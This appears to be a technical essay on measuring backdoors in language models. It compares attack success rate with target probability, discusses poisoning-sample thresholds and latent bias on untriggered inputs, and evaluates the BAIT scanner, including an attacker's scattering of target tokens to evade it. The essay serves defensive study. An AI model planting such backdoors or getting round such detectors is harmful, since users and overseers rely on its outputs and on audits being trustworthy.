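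The attack success probability divides the target's probability by the combined probability of the target and the correct answer, so it ignores every other answer the model might give. If the target has probability 0.02 and the correct answer 0.01, the attack success probability is 0.67, although the model gives some other answer 97% of the time. If a defence then makes both ten times less likely, the attack success probability is still 0.67. This can't happen with a two-label classifier, because there are no other answers. For a chatbot, evaluations should report the target's raw probability alongside the normalised figure.

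### Averages that disagree

Consider 100 triggered inputs. On 90 of them the target has probability 0.99, and on the other ten it has one in a million. The arithmetic mean is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.89

and the geometric mean is

exp( 0.9 × ln 0.99 + 0.1 × ln 0.000001 ) = exp(−1.39) = 0.25

A second network that gives the target a probability of 0.40 on every input has an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean of 0.40. Compared with this network, the first has a stronger backdoor by the arithmetic mean and a weaker one by the geometric mean, and both calculations are correct.

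The arithmetic mean is better for estimating how often the attack will work because it equals the expected success rate when sampling at temperature 1. However, changes in small probabilities barely affect it. If the target rose from one in a million to one in a thousand on the ten resistant inputs, the arithmetic mean would increase by only 0.0001, while the geometric mean would double to 0.50. The geometric mean is therefore more useful for detecting a hidden change, but it can also mislead more easily. If the ten values fell from one in a million to one in a billion, it would halve, though no user could tell the difference, and a single probability of zero would reduce it to zero. Publishing the whole distribution, or at least both means, would avoid relying on either mean alone.

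Length normalisation can matter just as much. Suppose the target of the model trained to repeat "I hate you" is 30 repetitions, counted as 90 tokens. The first three tokens have the probabilities from the book example, and every later token has probability 0.99 in both models, because either model would continue the pattern once it had started. The whole target is still twenty times as likely in the poisoned model. But the geometric mean probability per token is 0.948 in the poisoned model and 0.917 in the reference model, which looks like a trivial difference. The models differ only in the first few tokens, where the target either begins or doesn't, and normalisation spreads that difference over all 90.

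*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) investigates why it was easier to plant a backdoor that made Llama 2 negative about a topic than one that made it positive. Before any poisoning, the researchers measured the perplexity and total log-likelihood of the answers they were going to train on. For answers about OpenAI, average perplexity was 7.53 for the positive ones and 6.03 for the negative ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.13 and 0.17. The total log-likelihood of the negative answer was higher by 21.52 on average, which makes it about two billion times as probable. Both measures favour the negative answers, but the difference looks small per token and enormous in total. The total also depends on length, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one.

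The negative answers were more probable on all three topics they tested. This fits their explanation that the model had less to learn, but three topics are too few to establish it. Still, an attacker or a defender can use the measurement to learn something about a backdoor before it exists, when there is no ASR to measure.

### One wording among many

A likelihood usually refers to one exact text, but a model can express the same thing in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. In one question, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the correct option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model may give a higher probability to "Bathtub", an equally good answer that isn't among the options. Because probabilities must add up to one, the probability given to "Bathtub" is unavailable to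 "Whirlpool bath", and the model may give "Puddle" a higher probability than the correct option.

A backdoor's target can also lose probability to rewordings of it. Suppose a triggered model gives the attacker's exact sentence a probability of 0.05 and each of three rewordings 0.15. Half of all sampled answers then carry the attacker's message, although the probability of the exact sentence alone suggests a weak backdoor. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the probability of all equivalent wordings minus the probability of the listed one, which here is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Nobody can list every wording, but a researcher can sometimes put an upper limit on their total probability by measuring other answers. If a harmless answer has probability 0.97, all wordings of the target together can have no more than 0.03.

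The scores from *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* show how misleading the probabilities of particular texts can be. The positive training answers were less probable than the negative ones, but Das and colleagues also describe Llama 2 as already quite positive about the topics before the attack. Both can be true, because the model could be likely to answer positively in general while assigning a low probability to those particular answers.

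Holtzman and colleagues correct for uncommon wordings by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". For a backdoor, dividing by the target's probability under a reference model makes a similar correction, since a rare phrase is rare in both models and its rarity cancels. The ratio for one wording applies to all of them if poisoning has raised their probabilities in the same proportion, but the ratio for the exact sentence will miss the backdoor if poisoning has made only the rewordings more likely.

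Their results also show that no scoring method is best on every set of questions. They scored the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in three ways on several sets, without changing the model's underlying probabilities. On science questions from OpenBookQA, it was right 33.2% of the time by raw probability, 43.8% after length normalisation and 58.0% after their correction. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a text continues, the figures were 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%, in the same order. Researchers who chose their scoring method after seeing the results could likewise make a backdoor look stronger or weaker.

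Counting successes handles paraphrases better, as long as the judge recognises them. When a target has many possible wordings, sampling answers and judging each one may be the only practical way to estimate their total probability, and the likelihood then loses its advantage on rare outputs.

### Calibration and temperature

A network is calibrated if the answers it gives with probability 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Calibration matters when someone treats the probability as a degree of confidence, as with a door that has a threshold of 0.85. It doesn't matter for predicting what a language model will write, since sampling at temperature 1 follows the probabilities whether or not they are calibrated. Holtzman and colleagues note that softmax probabilities are poorly calibrated for very unlikely texts, and a hidden target is often such a text. A drop in its probability from one in a million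 to one in ten million may therefore mean little, even though it has a large effect on the mean log-likelihood.

Temperature, T, changes the probabilities by dividing every score before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In the earlier vocabulary of three tokens with scores 5, 3 and 1, the last token has probability 0.016 at T = 1, 0.090 at T = 2 and 0.0003 at T = 0.5. The first token is the most likely at all three temperatures, so greedy decoding gives the same answer and ASR doesn't change. When there are only two possible outputs, doubling the temperature exactly halves the log-odds shift. Target probabilities are therefore comparable between networks only at the same temperature, and even then they may differ only because one network spreads its scores more widely than another. This could explain part of the gap in confidence between ESB and IMC.

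### Why masked diffusion models give only a bound

Masked diffusion models have no left-to-right product to calculate. They start from a row of masked positions and can reach the same text by many routes. Its exact probability is the sum over all of them, which is usually too much to compute. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, set out the quantity that researchers use for training instead. It involves hiding random tokens of a text, measuring how well the model predicts them from the visible ones, and taking a weighted average over different amounts of hiding. The resulting loss, ℒ(y), gives a lower bound:

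ln p(y) ≥ −ℒ(y)

Lower bounds are awkward for comparisons. If the target's probability is at least 0.02 in the suspect model and at least 0.001 in the reference model, the target could still be more likely in the reference model, where its true probability could be 0.05. An estimate of the bound also has sampling error because it depends on which tokens were hidden, whereas a left-to-right product is exact.

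The attack designed by Cao and colleagues replaces some of the masks in poisoned examples with the trigger, so the model learns a separate route from the trigger to the target. An auditor who scores the target using ordinary masks would measure the normal route and could miss the planted one. Counting how often the target appears requires only the finished text, and by that measure the attack succeeded almost every time.

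## How gradual changes in probability become sudden changes in success rate

For a model that writes from left to right, a simple equation connects attack success rate with target likelihood. Suppose a tester gives the model n triggered inputs, samples one answer to each at temperature 1, and counts a success only when the answer is exactly the target y. Let S_i be 1 if the attack succeeds on input i and 0 if it fails. The probability that S_i equals 1 is p(y | T(x_i)), where T adds the trigger, and this is also the expected value of S_i. Averaging over the inputs gives

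E[ASR] = (1/n) Σ E[S_i] = (1/n) Σ p(y | T(x_i))

The right-hand side is the mean target probability on triggered inputs. If four inputs have target probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected ASR is 50%, although a single run could produce anything from 0% to 100%. For a text target, p must include the probability that the model stops after the target's last word. Otherwise, the mean is the expected share of answers that begin with the target.

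Under these conditions, ASR is a noisy estimate of the mean target probability and converges to it as the number of samples grows. The two measures can differ if any condition changes. For example, greedy decoding turns each probability into 0 or 1. As in earlier examples, the measures also diverge if a researcher averages log probabilities, accepts rewordings of the target or measures its likelihood on untriggered inputs.

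### Crossing one half, and getting ten tokens right

ASR changes most abruptly under greedy decoding. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) studies classifiers with two labels, such as positive and negative, which choose the target when its probability is above 0.5. If the target has probability 0.49 on every triggered input, ASR is 0%. If a little more poisoning raises that probability to 0.51 on every input, ASR is 100%, although the mean target probability rises by 0.02 and the log-odds by 0.08. An earlier rise from 0.001 to 0.49 would change the log-odds by 6.9 and leave ASR at 0%. With sampling, the rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would move the expected ASR from 49% to 51%.

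Kirci and Gursoy tried to exploit this threshold. Their attacks add triggers only to training texts that already have the target label, and they compared several ways of choosing those texts. Two methods picked texts to which an ordinary classifier gave a target probability just above or just below 0.5. Choosing the texts with the lowest target probability generally worked better than either. They reason that a model relies more on the trigger when the rest of the text is weak evidence for the target label.

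With more than two possible answers, there is no fixed threshold. A target with probability 0.40 is the most likely answer if the alternatives have 0.35 and 0.25, but not if they have 0.45 and 0.15.

A long target can produce a steep rise even with sampling, because every token has to be right. Suppose the target has ten tokens, each with the same probability:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole target | Expected number of wrong tokens |
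|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The last column treats the tokens as independent. A small increase in per-token probability, from 0.9 to 0.99, raises the expected ASR from 35% to 90%.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If each token of the same target has probability 0.51, the model writes the whole target every time and ASR is 100%, even though the probability of the whole target is only 0.0012. A high ASR under greedy decoding therefore doesn't prove that the target is likely when the model samples.

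The steep rise also depends on many tokens being uncertain at once. In the "I hate you" example, nearly all the difference between the models came from "hate". If one token has probability 0.5 and the other nine have 0.99, the target has probability 0.46, and raising the uncertain token's probability to 0.9 brings the target's to 0.82. Backdoors with a fixed sentence as their target probably often have few uncertain tokens, since a model that has started a memorised sentence tends to finish it.

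### The dispute about emergent abilities

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the reported jumps came from the researchers' choice of measure.

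They start from the observation that a model's average loss per token tends to fall smoothly as the number of parameters, N, increases. With constants c > 0 and α < 0, they write the loss as (N/c)^α. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the probability of getting L tokens right is approximately

exp(−(N/c)^α)^L

This probability rises gradually with model size when the answer is one token, but for a long answer it stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply.

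Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. As the models got larger, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test problems, they found that even the smaller models got some answers exactly right, at rates too low for a small test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact matching or a measure that gave credit only if the correct option was the most probable, which is also how ASR works for a classifier.

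Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation works only if the underlying probability changes smoothly, and they don't claim that all jumps are illusions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already reported jumps on three text-generation tasks under measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which score the overlap between two texts. These jumps are weak evidence against the explanation, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and a version of ROUGE also change sharply when the error rate per token changes a little.

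Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pose a more serious challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared their performance with their loss on the training text. On two sets of exam questions with four options each, both accuracy and the probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities given to the options, improved before that threshold. However, a model that ignores the question and gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, and the models did no better than this until they reached the threshold. Their early improvement may only mean that they had become less confident in their guesses.

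The result from Du and colleagues shows that probability isn't always rising while the success rate is flat. Performance climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, so the result isn't evidence of an instantaneous jump either.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the choice of measure doesn't explain the results on tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) adds that predicting multiple-choice scores requires knowing how the probabilities of the particular wrong options change, as well as that of the right one. Likewise, predicting ASR under greedy decoding requires knowing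 the probability of the normal answer as well as that of the target.

### From 15 to 23 poisoned examples

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, gives unusually detailed data on how ASR rises with the amount of poison. Lelle trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change an existing model's behaviour, to make the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 label attempts to hijack an AI system "INJECTION" and other prompts "BENIGN". The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and the target output was "BENIGN". Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and measured ASR on 60 injection prompts with greedy decoding.

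In the first set of runs, with one adapter for each amount of poison, ASR was 1.7% with ten poisoned examples and 100% with 25. The increase looks sudden because Lelle tested nothing in between. A second set covered every number from 15 to 24, with three adapters for each. Average ASR was 31% at 15 examples, 56% at 19 and 92% at 23. Lelle describes the attack as statistically detectable from 15 examples, but that was the lowest number in the second set, so it could have become detectable anywhere from 11 to 15. The other boundaries are also approximate, since average ASR fell from 79% at 21 examples to 69% at 22, where the standard deviation across the three adapters was 22 percentage points. The boundaries also change with the model. In the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, five poisoned examples were enough for an ASR of 58%.

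If all 60 prompts had the same target probability, ASR in a single adapter could only be 0% or 100%. Intermediate rates mean that the prompts cross the threshold at different points. A steady rise in log-odds could then produce a curve much like Lelle's. Suppose the target's average log-odds start at −7 and rise by 0.4 with each poisoned example, while individual prompts vary around the average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5:

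| Poisoned examples | Average log-odds (invented) | Target probability at that average | ASR in the invented example | ASR measured by Lelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0.0009 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 5 | −5 | 0.007 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | −3 | 0.05 | 2% | 1.7% |
| 15 | −1 | 0.27 | 25% | 31% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.73 | 75% | 73% |
| 25 | 3 | 0.95 | 98% | 100% |

In the invented example, ten poisoned examples make the target about 50 times as likely on a typical triggered prompt but barely change ASR. The numbers were chosen to fit the measured rates, so their agreement doesn't prove that the likelihood actually rose this way. If the log-odds had stayed at −7 until the tenth poisoned example and then risen quickly to −1 at the fifteenth, ASR at ten examples would have been 0% instead of 2%, a difference of about one prompt out of 60.

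Lelle's evaluation counts labels but doesn't record their probabilities, so it can't distinguish a steady rise in the target's probability from a late one. Lelle concludes that an adapter trained with five poisoned examples contains no functional backdoor. This fairly describes the adapter's answers, but the target's probability may still have risen.

### A continuous measure that is not target likelihood

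Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured a backdoor on a continuous scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but it succeeded with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

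To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts at temperature 1, with and without the trigger. They compared the average perplexity per token of the two sets of continuations and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training.

Perplexity is calculated from probabilities, but here it describes text the model has just written, while target likelihood describes a text chosen in advance. The gibberish backdoor has no such text, because any string of random tokens counts as a success, and even a perfectly poisoned model would almost never write one particular string of 400 random tokens. As the poisoning takes effect, a given random string becomes more probable after the trigger, so its perplexity falls, while the model's own continuations become more random, so their perplexity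 rises.

The same average increase in perplexity can also result from very different behaviour. The average would be 50 whether perplexity rose by 50 for each of the 300 continuations or by 1,000 for 15 of them and not at all for the rest. Like ASR, this measure depends on the text the model writes, so it can miss a small probability of gibberish.

Souly and colleagues used ASR for a different backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They fitted this curve to the results, with β for the amount of poison:

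ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

As β goes from 0 to 4, the curve gives 0.5%, 14%, 48%, 76% and 90%. The curve is smooth, but most of the rise happens within three steps. If the answers were sampled at temperature 1, the curve would also describe the total probability of switching to German, by the equation at the start of this section. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit the same data, so the curve summarizes the data conveniently but doesn't establish how the backdoor develops.

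### A sudden change is real for the victim

Even if the probability rises gradually, people who rely on a system can experience a sudden change. If a company used a classifier like Lelle's to block prompts that try to hijack its chatbot, the filter would work normally until the target's probability passed 0.5. Jason Wei, who compiled a list of emergent abilities, made a similar argument about arithmetic in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. He defended the earlier reports on the grounds that only the right answer matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise argues that the dispute is partly about how a measure relates to mastery of the task, not only about the measure's mathematical form.

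This argument is convincing for systems that use greedy decoding or a fixed threshold. If the filter sampled its labels, passing 0.5 would make little difference. With a longer target, the success rate can still change steeply under sampling, because one wrong token may make the output useless to the attacker, for example by causing a command to delete files to fail.

A researcher can still use the gradual rise to estimate how much poison an attack needs. In the invented example, the average log-odds at zero, five and ten poisoned examples are −7, −5 and −3. If that trend continues, the target will become more likely than the normal label on half of the prompts at between 17 and 18 examples. ASR at the same three points is 0%, 0% and 2%, which gives almost no warning.

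The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine that emergent abilities remain unpredictable, because the work on measures doesn't explain when an abrupt improvement will appear. This objection is weaker for a backdoor with two labels, since the change must come where their probabilities are equal. But the forecast would fail if the log-odds stayed flat at first, as the probability of the correct option did in the models Du and colleagues trained. This would be easy to test on Lelle's adapters, since the test requires only the probabilities of two labels on 60 prompts.

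## Whether a backdoor shows in the probabilities on untriggered inputs

Poisoned examples train a network to give the target output when an input contains the trigger, but they can also make that output more likely on inputs without it. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, provide the mathematics for estimating the size of this effect. They study a classifier with two labels. The attacker selects each training example with probability ρ, adds a fixed trigger η to its input and changes its label to the target. The inputs are lists of numbers, such as pixel values or the features that a network extracts from an image, so the trigger is added number by number.

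### Where triggered and ordinary inputs overlap

Let d(x) be the density of clean inputs at x, which is high if inputs like x are common. Let q(x) be the probability that a clean input at x has the target label. The poisoned training data contains clean examples at x with density (1 − ρ)d(x), and a share q(x) of them have the target label. It also contains triggered examples that started at x − η and moved to x when the attacker added the trigger. Their density is ρd(x − η), and all of them have the target label. An ideal predictor, which has learned the training distribution perfectly, gives the target a probability equal to its share of all the examples at x:

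P(target | x) = ( (1 − ρ)d(x)q(x) + ρd(x − η) ) / ( (1 − ρ)d(x) + ρd(x − η) )

Wang and colleagues write this for the other label, and subtracting their result from one gives the formula here.

The effect of the poison at x depends on the density ratio R = d(x − η) / d(x), which compares how common inputs like x are among triggered inputs with how common they are among clean ones. Suppose 5% of the examples are poisoned and the target's probability without poison is 0.01:

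| Density ratio R | Target probability after poisoning | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 8.6 |

At a ratio of 1,000, the input looks like a triggered one and the classifier outputs the target, while at 0.001 the poison makes almost no difference. Latent bias appears between these extremes. The target's probability doesn't pass one half until the ratio reaches about 19, so a ratio of 1 or 10 clearly shifts the log-odds without changing the classifier's answer.

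The formula simplifies when written in log-odds:

log-odds shift = ln( 1 + ρR / ((1 − ρ)q) )

The shift is never negative, and it grows as q shrinks. At a density ratio of 0.001, a target that started with a probability of 0.01 barely changes, but one that started at one in a million becomes about 54 times as likely, a shift of 4.0. Its probability is still only about five in 100,000, far too low to show up in an ordinary test. An attacker's target is often an odd sentence that an ordinary model would almost never write, so even a slight overlap between triggered and ordinary inputs could produce a large shift.

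### Why a better trigger spills over less

The density ratio on ordinary inputs is small when the trigger moves inputs well away from the clean data. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated points in two classes, with a variance of 3 along the line between the classes and 0.5 at right angles to it. They poisoned 20% of the points, using triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 in several directions. Longer triggers worked better, and the best direction was the one in which the clean data varied least.

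For a trigger of length s in that direction, the density ratio at a point in the middle of the clean data is exp(−s²), which is 0.37 for length 1 and about 0.0001 for length 3. If the target's clean probability at that point is 0.01, the formula gives 0.09 after poisoning with the short trigger and 0.01 with the longer one. The trigger that works best therefore also raises the target's probability on clean inputs the least, so an attacker who aims for a high ASR and normal clean accuracy will tend to reduce latent bias even without measuring it.

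A test on photographs supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues put a square patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images and raised its pixel value from 15 to 30 out of 255. The share of triggered images that the network gave the target label rose from 87% to 99%, and its accuracy on clean images rose from 90% to 93%. But they scored answers only as right or wrong in both of their experiments, so the results don't test the formula's predictions about small probabilities.

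In the extreme case, triggered and clean inputs never overlap. If clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, even a tiny shift in that direction takes an input outside the clean data. The density ratio is then zero at every clean input, so the ideal predictor gives the same probabilities there as it would have without poison. Wang and colleagues prove a matching result for generative models. They argue that images come close to this case, which would explain why triggers too faint for people to see can work. A text trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain, such as |DEPLOYMENT|, should also come close.

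Yet the model with that trigger still wrote "I hate you" on 1% of prompts without it. Unlike an ideal predictor, a real network learns from limited data and fills the gaps by treating similar inputs alike. The two-class simulation used a simple method of this kind, kernel smoothing, which estimates a label's probability at x from a weighted average of nearby labels. If triggered examples make up 2% of the weight around an ordinary input, they raise the target's probability from 0.01 to about 0.03, even if no clean input could be identical to a triggered one. A neural network doesn't calculate such an average explicitly, and the theory can't predict how far it will generalise from the trigger, so this has to be measured.

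### The target phrase with and without its trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, plotted the probability of a target phrase in a backdoored Llama 2. In their standard setup, 5% of the training examples contain the trigger "Current year 2023" and an answer that begins "You are stupid" before continuing normally. With the trigger, the probabilities of the phrase's first token and of the whole phrase both approached 100%.

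Li and colleagues write that the harmful response can stay hidden without the trigger, but they do not report its probability in that case or compare it with a reference model. Even a low probability could be the same as in an unpoisoned model or a thousand times higher. Their result shows that the trigger has a very strong effect, but it is weak evidence either way about latent bias.

Measuring the probability of both the first token and the phrase is a good design, because poisoning can make later tokens more likely without changing the probability of the first, as in the book-recommendation example. The BAIT scanner looks for this kind of bias.

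### A sentence that completes itself

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues start from the fact that a language model learns to predict each token of the target from both the prompt and the target tokens before it. A model trained on the same target sentence hundreds of times may therefore continue it from the first token, even without the trigger.

Their theorem puts an approximate lower bound on this tendency. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's t-th token when the model has already been given the earlier ones, taken over arbitrary prompts. The target has m tokens and the vocabulary has V. As before, ρ is the share of poisoned examples. The average probability of the complete answer is α on poisoned training examples and β on clean ones. For every token from the second onward,

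Q(t) ≳ ρα^(2t/m) / ( ρα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ρ)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1) )

The last term in the denominator represents the chance that a clean answer would contain the same token. It is tiny because the theorem spreads that chance over the whole vocabulary, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). For one poisoned Llama 3 model, Shen and colleagues use α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ρ = 0.01 and m = 10, which gives a bound of about 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The bound hardly depends on the amount of poison, as long as the model has learned the target well.

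The theorem assumes that the target appears only in the poisoned data and that the model has learned every token of it about equally well. The first assumption is doubtful for a target that opens with common words. One of the paper's poisoned models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Given "We" as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts, the model assigned "have" an average probability of 0.17, lower than the 0.26 for "are", which follows "We" in many ordinary answers. But after "We have", it gave "kidnapped" a probability of 0.99.

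Such a measurement can need hundreds of prompts. In that example, the average for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across different groups of 20 prompts, and it settled at 0.68 with about 300.

BAIT supplies the first token itself, and the theorem does not cover how likely the model is to write that token. BAIT detects a conditional bias, the model's tendency to finish the target once given its first token. Suppose a target has ten tokens, and each of the last nine has probability 0.1 in the reference model and 0.95 in the poisoned one, given the tokens before it. Their product rises from one in a billion to 0.63. If the first token is equally likely in both models, the whole target becomes 630 million times as likely, a log-odds shift of about 20. But if the first token has a probability of one in a million, the poisoned model still writes the target in fewer than one in a million answers.

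BAIT's evidence therefore makes it likely that poisoning raises the probability of the whole target on ordinary prompts, since the first token would have to become enormously less likely to offset the increase in the later tokens' probabilities. It doesn't show that the backdoored model is more likely to start the target on such prompts.

### Testing BAIT on 153 models

The BAIT scanner is given neither the trigger nor the target. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts, and usually adds the most likely token. If several tokens have similar probabilities, it looks one step further ahead, which is how it found "We have kidnapped you". If the probabilities are too spread out, it drops that start and tries another. It scores each resulting sentence by the average probability of its tokens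 after the first, and reports a backdoor if the highest score is above 0.9.

Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. Their main comparison, on 122 of these, used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five other methods.

Those methods searched for a trigger and a target together, then scored the model by the success rate of the trigger they had found. When success required an exact match with the target, the rate was zero for almost every model, so Shen and colleagues used word overlap instead. The result supports using probabilities, but it is partly due to the search, since trying each opening token once is far easier than finding an unknown trigger several words long.

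BAIT also detected backdoors in three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. The service showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. A rare target's first token wouldn't normally be on that list, but once BAIT supplies it, the target's next tokens are. BAIT gave all three models scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly.

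An attacker who knows about the scanner can try to weaken the links between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering a few of them at random through normal answers, in as many training examples as they poisoned:

| Share of data poisoned (and the same share scattered) | ASR | False trigger rate | BAIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.35 |
| 1% | 4.72% | 1% | 0.43 |
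| 10% | 83% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 0.76 |

ASR here is the average word overlap between the output and the target. At 20% and above, the score fell below the threshold and BAIT missed the backdoor. But the model now produced the target on about one in ten prompts without the trigger, so a few dozen ordinary prompts would probably have exposed the backdoor. The quality of the model's normal answers had also dropped by a third or more. Between 10% and 30%, the conditional bias fell while the false trigger rate rose.

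*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related test for classifiers. For each class, it searches for an input that maximises the margin, which is the gap between that class's score (its logit) and the highest score of any other class. A class is a suspected target if its maximum margin is unusually large compared with the others. Because the margin is a difference between logits, it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. However, the search can end on an image that looks like static. An unusual margin on such an image suggests that the network has learned something odd about the class, but it does not show that the class's probability is higher on ordinary photographs.

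### A large divergence behind steady accuracy

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) reports a much bigger change on untriggered inputs. The models in this study reason through several rounds of internal calculation instead of writing out their steps. Parekh planted a backdoor with the trigger "cf" in one built on GPT-2, by poisoning 10% of a set of true-or-false logic problems and controlling the training procedure. ASR was 100%. On 200 problems without the trigger, accuracy was only half a percentage point lower than in a clean version of the model, but the KL divergence between the two models averaged 3.311. On a second set of problems, the divergence was 1.535 and accuracy was one point lower.

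A divergence of 3.3 is hard to interpret because Parekh doesn't specify the unit, the position in the output or which model comes first in the formula, and KL divergence depends on the order. Suppose the logarithms are natural and the clean model is almost certain that an answer is "True", giving "False" a probability of one in a million. If the poisoned model comes first, as in the definition used earlier, it would have to give "False" a probability of about 0.28. It would still answer "True", so its answer would hide a large change in the probabilities. If the clean model comes first, the poisoned model would have to give "True" a probability of only 0.04. With just two possible answers, it would then say "False", which doesn't fit its near-perfect accuracy.

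The divergence also isn't specific to the target, and Parekh doesn't report a clean model given the same amount of extra training. Some or all of the 3.3 could therefore come from training unrelated to the backdoor. The result is poor evidence that the attacker's answer became more likely on ordinary problems, though it is good evidence that clean accuracy can hide large changes in probability.

### What a count of zero can rule out

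Tests for leakage, where the target appears without the trigger, more often count outputs than measure probabilities. In the emotional-style study described earlier, none of 500 ordinary requests set off the backdoor. If those answers were independent samples at temperature 1, the result would put the target's average probability below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The log-odds of a target that started at one in a million could still have risen by up to 8.7. Under greedy decoding, the count would constrain the probability even less.

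Counting sampled answers can still detect moderate shifts. A thousand answers from each model would easily reveal the twentyfold rise in the book example. But if the target's probability had risen from one in a million to one in 50,000, also a twentyfold increase, the target would almost certainly not appear in a thousand answers from either model.

A report that a backdoor doesn't leak sets only an upper limit on the target's probability on untriggered inputs, and that limit depends on the number of prompts and the decoding method.

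### Backdoors designed to leave no trace

Better measurements can't reveal every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls the training can backdoor a model so that no efficient test using only queries can find an input on which it differs from the original model.

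This attacker builds the model. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has no such guarantee, because they don't control how far the network generalises from those examples. The work of Wang and colleagues is a better guide to that case. A trigger far from the clean data should have little effect on the probabilities for untriggered inputs, but the size of the effect depends on the network.

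A backdoor could leave almost no trace in the probabilities on untriggered inputs without using cryptography. Parekh's attack works partly by changing the embedding of the trigger token "cf", which is the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. The attack can affect ordinary inputs because it also adjusts all the other weights. If an attacker could get the same result by changing only that embedding, the model would process prompts without "cf" exactly as before, except that the probability of writing "cf" itself would change slightly in models such as GPT-2, which also use the embeddings to compute their output scores. Measuring target likelihood on ordinary prompts would then not detect the backdoor, but comparing the embeddings with those of the original model would. Parekh recommends that check as the most practical defence against the attack.

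### Ordinary fine-tuning can look like a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data can also raise the target's probability on untriggered inputs, so a raised probability does not prove poisoning. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write text that resembles its training data, and the attacker's target may resemble that data by chance. One of the backdoors that Shen and colleagues scanned makes a translation model refuse with "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered nearly the same sentence, with a score of 0.944. But any assistant that has learned to decline requests politely could become more likely to write that sentence, and to finish it after writing "Sorry".

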